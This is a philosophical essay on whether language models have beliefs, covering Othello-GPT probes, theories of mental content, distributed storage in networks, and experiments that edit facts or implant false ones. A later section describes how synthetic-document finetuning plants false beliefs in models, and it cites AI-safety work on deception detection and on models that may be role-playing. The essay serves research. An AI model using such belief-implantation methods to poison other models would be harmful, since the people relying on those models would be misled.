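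Engineers face the disjunction problem whenever they name a feature in a network. They commonly look at the inputs that activate it most and choose a label that fits. If a feature responds to pictures of dogs, they might call it "dog" and then test it on wolves. If it also responds to wolves, the test doesn't settle whether it represents dogs and sometimes misfires, or represents both dogs and wolves and works correctly. Landau and Keren also cite a proof that the number of accidental correlations between activations and properties grows with the size of the model, so there are more ways to mislabel a feature in a larger network.

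What counts as a disjunction also depends on the vocabulary. "Mine" is a better label than a colour for what Othello-GPT uses. But defined in terms of colour, "mine" means "black on Black's turn or white on White's turn", which sounds like the contrived content that philosophers want to exclude. Nanda and colleagues take the better fit of "mine" as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

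Dretske's own solution was to tie content to a learning period. A state means what it carried information about by the end of that period, and later departures from that correlation count as errors. This is easier to apply to a network than to a person, since training usually has a definite end. But by the end of training the D3 state correlated with the list of moves as well as with the board, so Dretske's solution doesn't settle which of the two it represents.

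### Fodor's zebras

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem by comparing a concept's causes. On his theory, a concept means "zebra" if zebras cause it as a matter of law and anything else that causes it does so only because zebras do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with a mule painted with stripes. If zebras stopped triggering the concept, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would go on triggering it even if painted mules didn't. Philosophers call this *asymmetric dependence*, and on Fodor's theory it is why applying the concept to a painted mule is a mistake.

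Suppose the D3 state occurs late in a long game even though the disc on D3 is the opponent's. On Fodor's theory, this is an error if the state occurs in such games only because it generally occurs when the disc is the player's own. This dependence seems plausible, since the network has presumably failed to register a flip that it normally would.

The list of moves poses a harder problem for Fodor's test. If someone typed the same tokens without a game being played, the D3 state would still occur. But if the tokens stopped causing it, no game could cause it either. The state's link to the board therefore depends on its link to the tokens, so by Fodor's test the state seems to be about tokens. Fodor faced a similar objection about perception, because zebras affect people only through patterns of light. He replied that no particular pattern is needed and that the possible patterns are open-ended.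 Similarly, a vast number of move lists leave the player with a disc on D3, and it is hard to say what they have in common without mentioning the board. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the relevant cause is what the lists have in common rather than each individual list.

### Maps that fit twice

On structural theories, a set of states represents a domain when the relations among the states mirror the relations within the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Such a representation can be partly wrong, since a map that is right overall can put one town in the wrong place. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their Othello-GPT probes for each square and found that neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other in a distorted grid. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and disc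 ownership as distinct concepts, and uses probes based on the kind of vector code that Smolensky proposed for thoughts about John and Mary.

The same internal states can resemble a thing in more than one way, though, and Othello provides an unusually clear example. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged, turns every legal game into another legal game, and moves D3 to E6. So if the network's states mirror the board when we match one of them with D3, they mirror it equally well when we rotate all the matches and pair that state with E6. Structure alone therefore can't determine which square the state is about.

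The connection between tokens and squares determines what the internal states represent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this connection as a convention, one of the "bridge principles" that link the network to the game. A causal account of the connection would also depend on a convention. The program that generated the games produced the token "D3" when it filled a certain cell in its memory, but that cell stands for D3 rather than E6 only because a programmer decided so.

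Agreement between networks doesn't settle which board their states represent either. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. This is good evidence that the first result was not a quirk of one network. But if all seven share the same structure, it also fits the rotated board in each of them.

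### What the state is for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan did most to develop, explain a state's content by its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and a heart that stops fails to perform that function. In the same way, a state in a frog's brain might mean "fly" because frogs with such a state caught flies. A bee sometimes sets off the state too, but this is an error because responding to bees is not the state's function.

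Training plays the role of natural selection for Othello-GPT. It kept the weights that produced the D3 state at the right times because those weights led to better predictions. If the state now occurs when the disc is the opponent's, it is malfunctioning. Millière and Buckner describe a way to check such a diagnosis, using grammatical number as their example. To apply it to Othello, a researcher would wait for the network to predict an illegal move, then use the probe to see whether the activations encode a wrong board. If they do, the researcher would correct only that part of the activations. If the network then predicts a legal move, the original mistake was probably a misrepresentation rather than an error later in the process. The test assumes that a theory has already fixed what the state is supposed to represent.

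Functions can also be hard to determine. Karen Neander, who studied the similar case of toads, held that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, while other philosophers have said it represents flies or food. Catching small, dark, moving things and catching food both explain why toads survived, because the small, dark, moving things in their ponds were usually food.

Donald Davidson's Swampman raises a different problem for teleosemantic theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a man. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a strict teleosemantic theory his states mean nothing, although he talks just as the man would. A file of random numbers that happened to match Othello-GPT's weights would be in the same position. Landau and Keren report Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but acquires them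 as he learns from success and failure. On that account, the accidental network would not acquire contents if it never received feedback, even though it would make the same predictions as Othello-GPT. People who find this absurd have a reason to look for content in present structure and causes. But a teleosemanticist can accept the result, since a banknote produced by accidental ink spills wouldn't be money either.

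### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from these theories, rather than choosing one theory, and argue that language models meet all five. They argue that a model's internal states carry information, as probes confirm, and have effects, as interventions confirm. They also argue that the model reasons with these states in something like the ways people do, that the states' structure mirrors what they represent, and that training selected these states.

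Othello-GPT is the main case for the first two conditions. For structure, they cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, in which GPT-3 was given the names and numerical codes of shades of red and could then give roughly the right codes for blues. For reasoning, they cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose linear probes recovered the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained on text. They also cite a network trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, which first memorised the answers in its training data and later developed a general method.

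This is a strong reply to anyone who says that text prediction rules out inner representation, but it is less clear that it establishes representation in ChatGPT. The evidence for different conditions comes from different networks, and some of it, such as the colour experiment, concerns answers rather than activations. So it doesn't follow that any single state in one chatbot meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that even robot vacuum cleaners meet some of the conditions to a degree, and they argue only that language models meet them more fully.

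The weakest step concerns selection. Natural selection works on random mutations, while training adjusts the weights directly to reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this objection that both processes create a difference between normal and abnormal performance, which seems right. A more serious doubt, which Millière and Buckner trace to Patrick Butlin, is whether predicting the next token could give a state the function of tracking anything other than text.

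In Othello-GPT, training could plausibly give an internal state the function of tracking the board. The board determined which moves could come next in the training games, so a state that tracked the board improved the predictions because it tracked the board. The network also responded appropriately when its activations were altered to match boards that no list of legal moves could produce. This counts against the view that the state's function is to classify lists of moves, because it is simpler to describe the altered activations as representing an impossible board than as a set of claims about past moves that can't all be true.

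Ordinary text is different, because people write false things. Many writers have described Napoleon as unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. A state that tracks what people write about Napoleon's height helps a model predict the next token more than a state that tracks his actual height. On a teleosemantic theory, the first state might therefore mean "people call Napoleon short". Similarly, the state for New Orleans could represent what people write about the city's location rather than the location itself. The two almost always agree, so selection cannot favour a state that tracks one over a state that tracks the other.

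Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, and give the example of a physics textbook. The answer works best when a model has to continue text unlike any it has seen. To complete a new problem about colliding balls, it helps to track something about collisions, just as it helps Othello-GPT to track discs. The answer works less well for isolated facts that a model could pick up by copying what most people write. A model trained on text may therefore represent physical processes more clearly than it represents the location of one city.

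### Can text alone connect a model to the world?

Many people doubt that a system trained only on text could represent anything outside the text. Stevan Harnad raised this *grounding problem* in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could go from one string of shapes to another without ever finding out what any of them stood for.

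Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to extend the objection to language models. Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer one of the people itself. But it has never seen a coconut or a tree, and the words in its messages seem to mean something only to the person who reads them.

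Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, respond by separating several things that researchers call grounding. The kind that matters is *referential* grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. Harnad thought that programs needed *sensorimotor* grounding, which connects a word to sights, sounds and movements, as the word "football" might be connected to a memory of kicking. But connecting a word to an image only links two representations, and doesn't explain what makes the image about footballs.

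They illustrate the difference with an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained on millions of such recordings would connect words with sights and movements as richly as any person. Yet it would have learned only to predict recordings, as a language model learns to predict text. If text is a barrier between a model and the world, so are recordings. By this argument, adding pictures to a chatbot's training data doesn't solve the problem by itself, although Goldstein and Levinstein regard models that process images as a fairly easy answer to the sceptic.

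According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, referential grounding requires a causal or informational link to the world and a history that gives a state the function of using that link. The link can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a language model. A barometer is also linked indirectly to the storm it predicts, since a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

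The Napoleon example shows why the history is harder to supply. Millière and Buckner summarise the proposed solution, which is that if human raters prefer accurate answers in a model's later training, that training favours states that help the model to be accurate about the world, not merely to continue a text. On this view, a model trained only on text could represent cats, while a model trained on both pictures and text might not, if nothing in its training rewarded accuracy about the world.

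Raters reward what they believe, so a rater who thinks Napoleon was short will reward the myth. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because children also learn much of what they know from adults who are sometimes wrong, and their thoughts are still about Napoleon. The argument is strongest where the reward depends on checking. If a program runs the code that a model writes and rewards the model only when the code works, the reward depends on what the code does, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

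Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands anything. A vehicle theorist can answer that grounding would link the vehicle to a proposition, though the link between believer and vehicle would need separate evidence.

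### Content on loan

Words on a page are about something only because people use them that way. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. John Searle held that running a program can never give a computer any other kind. In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

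The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand. Intuitions about this case differ. But most theorists of content agree with Searle that formal rules alone don't fix meaning, which is why they also appeal to causes in the world or a history of selection. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot with cameras, and objected that the cameras would only supply more symbols. To keep his conclusion, he had to hold that minds also need the specific causal powers of brains, and he never explained in detail what these were.

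Dennett argued that human meanings are derived, just as a machine's are. He described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight works, the state that used to mean "quarter" comes to mean the Panamanian coin, because detecting that coin is now its function. Most people would say that this meaning derives from the owner's purposes. Dennett thought human meanings derive from natural selection in a similar way, since it gave our brains their functions. On this view, Othello-GPT's states can have content even though they got their functions from a training process that people set up. The choice between D3 and E6 is different, because the training process doesn't determine it and a human convention has to.

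Derived meaning may be enough for a chatbot's *output*. Millière and Buckner discuss Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that a language model resembles a library, whose books mean something because of the people who wrote them. But chatbots can apparently introduce names that no human author used first, for instance for parts of a picture they have just made out of keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model might then have intentions of its own, if attributing them best explains what it does.

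### If meaning begins with experience

According to *phenomenal intentionalism*, the most basic kind of aboutness is just conscious experience, so a theory of content should start there rather than with causes, structure or functions. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici argues that anyone who has a bluish experience already represents blueness, whatever caused the experience. Even a brain in a vat, cut off from the ordinary world, would seem to represent things by having experiences. The view may also avoid the disjunction problem, because the experience itself is supposed to determine what it represents.

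The main difficulty for this view is that much of what people believe isn't in consciousness. A person who believes that plaid ties are hideous still believes it while asleep. Someone who thinks that the mental "supervenes" on the physical may experience only the word and a vague image of one thing above another. Mendelovici replies that people ascribe further content to their own states, much as someone at a dinner table can make a salt shaker stand for a getaway car by saying that it does. This further content is derived, but from the thinker's own conscious mind.

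If phenomenal intentionalism is right, no experiment on Othello-GPT could show that its states have content of their own unless the network is conscious. When a researcher labels a direction "mine", the direction would have that meaning only for the researcher. A critic can reply that cognitive scientists have long explained perception using unconscious representations, such as those of objects' edges, and that these explanations work whether or not anyone experiences the representations. Phenomenal intentionalists can grant that the explanations are useful but deny that such representations are about things in the same way thoughts are. They would then need to say why content that can be wrong, and that explains what a system does, isn't enough for belief.

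### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts that brains and computers have inner vehicles, but thinks the everyday content of these vehicles is not part of the theory that explains how the systems work. That theory describes a mathematical function and how the system computes it. For example, part of the visual system might compute how sharply the light changes from one point to the next. Scientists say it represents edges because in our surroundings sharp changes usually come from edges. If sharp changes usually came from shadows instead, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but scientists would say it represents shadows. Egan calls such content a *gloss*, which scientists choose partly to suit what they want to explain.

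The Othello experiments fit this description rather well. The full explanation of why the network predicts a given move is a long series of additions and multiplications, and "D3 is mine" appears nowhere in it. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. They ask whether a number in a network equal to that square should be called a complicated representation of distance or a simple representation of distance squared. They conclude that the natural choice may depend on the observer.

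But the gloss on Othello-GPT is more than a convenience, because it enabled researchers to predict which moves the network would choose after they altered its activations, even on boards it could never have encountered. It also helps explain the network's success. The arithmetic explains why the network predicts F5, but an explanation of why such predictions are so reliably legal has to mention the board. Egan can accept both points, since she thinks a gloss connects a computation to the achievement that scientists wanted to explain. She denies, however, that any further fact makes one gloss uniquely correct.

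If Egan's view applied to belief, it would have an awkward consequence for the vehicle account. Galileo's trial was about whether he believed that the earth moves, and it would be strange if the answer depended on what a scientist studying his brain wanted to explain. A vehicle theorist can avoid this by insisting on a theory, such as teleosemantics, that fixes content independently of anyone's interests. Someone who accepts Egan's view of networks can instead say that a model's states have content in the sense useful to engineers, but that belief requires something less dependent on anyone's interests.

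## Are a neural network's beliefs stored as separate representations?

Othello-GPT's D3 state lasts only while the network processes one position. Many human beliefs last for years, and people seem to gain and lose them one at a time. A vehicle account of such beliefs needs vehicles that last and are perhaps separate from one another. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that a certain kind of neural network has no separate vehicles for what it has learned. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs.

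Their argument starts from an assumption of commonsense psychology, which they call *propositional modularity*, that each belief has a content, is distinct from other beliefs, and can cause thoughts and actions by itself. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. Commonsense psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he used the first belief, the second, or both. The argument about the woman in the café relied on the same assumption.

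Many psychological models of memory stored beliefs as separate representations. In a "semantic network", for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a particular search activated it.

### The seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, to show how a network might store propositions without a separate representation for each. It had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, where the first half stands for dogs and the second for having fur. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1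 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

Everything the network learned is stored in 68 connection weights and five "biases", numbers added to the units' totals. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, each of which also affects many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition contributed to a given answer.

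They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. The weights of the two neural networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Nothing the two networks had in common in their weights and units would explain why both stored the information that dogs have fur.

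This comparison shows less than it seems to, because training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions could also differ throughout. A better test would be to train Network A further on "fish have eggs" alone and see what changed. Researchers now do something very similar with language models.

Even if a network has no separate representation for each belief, concluding that there are no beliefs takes a further argument. Ramsey and colleagues compare beliefs to caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, which turned out not to exist. But Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and nobody concludes that the planets he described don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates theories about things that don't exist from mistaken theories about things that do. William Lycan would keep the word "belief" for whatever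 information-bearing inner state science finds, even if it has few of the properties people expect. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by this standard phlogiston exists too, and is really oxygen.

They defend only the conditional claim, and acknowledge that someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use it to reject this kind of network as a model of the mind. That response is harder to justify for language models, because we are certain that they are neural networks and much less certain that they have beliefs.

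### Weights or activations?

Some critics answered that Network A's activations do include a separate state for each proposition. When the network processes "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other propositions produce different values, so each proposition has its own point in a four-dimensional space.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that, unlike standing beliefs, these patterns don't last. Each activation pattern exists only while the network has the corresponding proposition as its input, and the network can have only one at a time. A language model's activations are far richer and could carry many contents at once, but they too depend on the text the model is processing.

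When Goldstein and Levinstein claim that a model's states refer to things and can be true or false, they mean its activations, not its weights. If they are right, the model has candidates for occurrent beliefs, but its standing beliefs would have to correspond to something in the weights.

The critics next proposed that a standing belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the right activation pattern. Such dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues object that they aren't separate, since the same weights underlie all of them. They see no way to say that the disposition concerning the train played a part in an inference while the one concerning the hotel did not. This isn't a problem for a dispositionalist about belief, but a vehicle theorist who wants standing beliefs to be separate causes has to find some part or aspect of the weights that is responsible for one content and not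 for others.

Language models also have a third place for information, the prompt, which Network A lacked. Critics pointed out in 1990 that Henry can learn where his keys are by being told once, whereas a network would need retraining. People can now tell a language model such a fact in the prompt, and the sentence remains available for the rest of the conversation without any change to the weights. This information lasts longer than a passing thought but disappears with the conversation, unless a program saves the text.

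### Separate facts in shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where an observer would struggle to find them, and still erase only that sentence. They thought it was up to their critics to show that networks do something like this.

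A very small network shows how it could happen. Suppose it has two inputs, two outputs and four weights. Let dogs be (1, 1), fish (1, −1), fur (4, 2) and scales (2, 6), and let the network compute:

> first output = 3 × first input + 1 × second input
>
> second output = 4 × first input − 2 × second input

For dogs this gives (4, 2), or fur, and for fish it gives (2, 6), or scales. We can write the four weights as a sum:

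> [3, 1; 4, −2] = [2, 2; 1, 1] + [1, −1; 3, −3]

The first grid on the right gives fur for dogs and (0, 0) for fish. The second gives scales for fish and (0, 0) for dogs. Both facts contribute to all four weights, but subtracting the first grid would delete the fact about dogs and leave the fact about fish unchanged. So information can be spread over the same weights and still be separate.

The separation is complete only because the codes for dogs and fish are at right angles. If the code for wolves were (1, 0.8), subtracting the first grid would change the output for wolves from (3.8, 2.4) to (0.2, 0.6). Facts about similar things would then be only partly separate.

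Whether a network computes with continuous quantities is a different question from whether it stores facts separately. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) contrasts the continuous vectors of language models with discrete propositional units, but the numbers in this example could also vary continuously.

Nobody would see the two grids by looking at the weights one at a time, and several philosophers have argued more generally that something can exist without appearing in the lowest-level description. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares networks with quantum physics, whose basic theory doesn't mention tables and chairs but doesn't imply that there are none. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that biologists study mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to whole organisms,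 without treating one level as the real one. They doubt that a neural network has a single correct division into parts. Their view makes it easier to accept separate states at a higher level, but it also weakens the claim that those states are the network's true parts rather than one useful way of dividing it.

Radu Bogdan rejects the first premise of the 1990 argument. He holds that commonsense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and is not committed to any particular design for the mind. If he is right, saying that Henry forgot one thing implies nothing about how his brain stored it. But this reply can't help vehicle theorists, because they want to make claims about the mind's design.

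The comparison with tables is also only as good as the evidence that something separate exists at the higher level. The most direct evidence comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who divided all the weight matrices in a small language model into components of the same simple form as the grids above. The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes what such a component does:

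> contribution = g × (v · x) × u

Here x is the list of incoming activations, v is the direction the component reads from, and u is the direction it writes to. The number g is zero when the component doesn't matter for the current token.

Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered for any given token. They had trained the decomposition so that removing the others, in any combination, would affect the output as little as possible. So it makes sense to ask which of these components the network used for a given token, even though the information is distributed.

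When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that mattered, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. More importantly, one of the components they describe responds to the word "it", another to line breaks, and another to "and", "or" and "but". These components aren't propositions, so a network can have separate working parts without having a separate part for each belief.

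### Editing one fact

Another way to look for separate beliefs is to try to change one. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examined whether changing one belief in a model also changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues described how to find a fact in a model and overwrite it. They disrupted the model's activations for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored them one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. This led them to certain middle layers, where a small, targeted change to the weights could make the model place the tower in Rome. They seemed to have found where the belief was stored.

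A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers this method identified did not predict where editing worked best. Successful editing is therefore poor evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made. A driver can change a car's route by turning the steering wheel, but the route isn't stored in the wheel. Some facts may not have a single location. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traced how models recall facts learned in later training, and found that both attention and the small networks in the final layers contribute.

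### Implanting a fact by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test that Network A needed. They added one false fact to a trained model, Llama 3.3 70B, and examined what else changed. They repeated this with 24 facts, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which descends from the 2022 editing method. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the false fact were true. They then trained the model under study on these and 40,000 ordinary web documents.

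The researchers tested how far each fact spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it only indirectly. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether the answers fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training produced answers that fitted the false fact. Editing did not, and often implanted only one aspect or consequence of the fact.

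When challenged, models usually continued to affirm facts they had been trained on, but mostly abandoned facts given only in a prompt. They still affirmed the trained facts when the researchers told them that they had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against those facts over four turns. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, seldom changed its answers when it had more time to reason.

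The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the *cube* of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A defender of fragmented belief could compare this with David Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street. The model's behaviour is harder to describe in terms of a single sentence that is either in the belief box or not.

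*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models trained on false facts may be playing a role, and that what they seem to believe may depend on context. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this concern by telling an ordinary model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the trained models, did poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. This makes it less likely that the trained models were simply pretending, though training could also have produced a more stubborn kind of role-play.

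The most informative result for the vehicle account is that when the training documents only paraphrased one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as when they were varied, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. If training placed a sentence in a store that all the model's reasoning could draw on, variety shouldn't matter so much. The model's ability to use the fact across tasks seems to come partly from practice in using it in different settings. A vehicle theorist might answer that the paraphrases taught the model a form of words rather than the proposition. But then whether a model has stored a proposition depends on how widely the model can use it, which is very close to the dispositionalist view.

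*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports the same problem from work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The models could answer direct questions about implanted facts but often did not use them during tasks. Documents that resembled the tasks helped. For example, to influence a model that is rewriting code in a particular programming language, a document might need to mention that language rather than discuss what regulators like in general.

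The change that implants a fact can be compact, however. Slocum and colleagues usually allowed 64 components of the simple grid form for each weight matrix they changed. A single component per matrix did much worse after one pass through the documents, but worked well after ten. This doesn't show that the facts a model learned in its original training are stored as compactly.

These experiments also added more than one proposition. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, because a fact alone leaves too much open. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. Adding a belief with many consequences to a person or a machine, while keeping all their other beliefs fixed, makes the whole set less coherent.

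Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect without retraining for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put facts there that the model had never seen, and counted how often it acted on one without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

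Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact, and these facts held up less well under pressure than facts trained individually. The result still complicates the idea that a model stores lasting knowledge in its weights and passing thoughts in its activations. Training changed the weights so that the model treated text in a certain place as something it already knew, but the fact itself was only in the prompt.

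### What else changes

Henry is supposed to be able to forget one thing and nothing else. Changes to a language model are usually less tidy. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) expresses the result of an edit as a sum:

> new facts = old facts + intended change + ripple effects

Some ripple effects involve the same subject, and many of these are desirable. If a model comes to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also change its directions for getting there. Other ripple effects affect facts that seem unrelated but have similar internal representations, as with dogs and wolves in the small example.

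*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model trained on a short text in which the colour vermilion appeared in an unusual context. The model then also answered unrelated questions about colour with "vermilion". Researchers could predict the strength of such effects from the probability the model assigned to the keyword before it was trained on the text. But when they trained a model on two texts with different themes together, the texts had the same effect and didn't interfere with each other.

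Slocum and colleagues found that without the ordinary web documents and a marker at the start of each synthetic one, their models tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for researchers to work out what the subject was. Sutradhar and Roger found a less obvious effect when they asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Training in a single false fact made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River".

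These effects count against the idea that training adds one separate item to memory. But the training is also unusual, and a person who read thousands of articles about baking cakes at 450°F, and little else, would probably bring it up at odd moments too. The spillover shows that changing one of a model's beliefs can affect others, but it doesn't show that beliefs can never be changed independently.

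Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found a different failure, which they call Negation Neglect. Models trained on documents that marked a claim as false or fictional tended to learn the claim as true. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. They suggest that training favours representing claims as true, and that a model can learn to include the negation but tends to lose it with further training. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports the same effect for documents labelled as fiction.

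This partly resembles the sleeper effect in people, because the claim outlasts the warning attached to it. But a belief also needs the right role, and these models failed to store "this is what the story says" differently from "this is so". Models can learn this distinction, since they learn from ordinary training that Hogwarts is fictional. The experiments suggest that the difference between believing and merely representing depends on the training and isn't a fixed feature of how a model stores things.

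### Does belief require separate storage?

Strict propositional modularity, the view that training could add or remove any one belief without disturbing anything else, doesn't describe language models well. Any beliefs they have are at best partly separate, to a degree that depends on the subject and the training method. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that belief is often not a yes-or-no matter, though his cases were about people.

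If belief required strict modularity, language models would probably have no standing beliefs, but people might not have any either. Ramsey and colleagues left open whether human memory works like Network A, and their argument gives no reason to think that it meets that requirement. They also allowed that one belief may depend on many others, so even their version of common sense doesn't require Henry's belief about the keys to be independent of everything else he knows about cars and refrigerators.

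A weaker version of the vehicle account follows Fodor, who required an explicit representation only for a thought that is active. On this version, a model could have a standing belief because its weights reliably produce the right activations when the subject comes up, even if the same weights produce thousands of other activations. Distributed storage would then be no objection, though the account of standing belief would be largely dispositional.

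This version still requires beliefs to act as separate causes when they are used. Researchers could test for this in a case like Clouseau's. Suppose a language model has both pieces of information and concludes that the butler is lying. Researchers could alter the activations that carry the information about the hotel, check whether the model still reaches that conclusion, and then do the same for the train. If only the second change affected the conclusion, it would be reasonable to say that the model inferred the lie from the information about the train, not the information about the hotel, even though the same weights stored both. If no intervention could affect one without the other, a vehicle theorist should accept that the model had no single reason of the kind that common sense attributes to Clouseau.

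## Do language models represent statements as true, and does that guide their output?

The experiment on Clouseau's two beliefs could show which piece of information a model used to conclude that the butler was lying, but not that the model took the information to be true, because a model also uses false statements when it writes a story or argues someone's case. Researchers have therefore looked for a state inside language models that distinguishes true statements from false ones on any subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this an internal representation of truth. A model with one would in effect tag each sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and use the tag to work out what to write.

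Economists can find out what people believe without looking inside them. They might ask a woman for her probability x that it will rain, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She maximises her expected payment by reporting her actual probability. This method fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not be motivated by it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs there, though they don't hold that belief always requires an inner representation.

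### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that most of the statements a state marks as true are true, on subjects the model should know about. True beliefs would help explain why models perform so well, but calling a state a belief would explain nothing if it marked truth badly and this made no difference to the model's performance. Researchers test accuracy with settled facts, such as which country a city is in, and a state fails if it does no better than chance. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to require accuracy rather than reasonableness because reasonableness is much harder to measure, although a false belief might be reasonable for a model trained on thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F.

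*Coherence* requires that the marks fit together. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark, and its marks for sentences joined by "and" or "or" should be consistent with its marks for their parts. If rewording a statement changed its mark, nobody could say what the model believed. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1.

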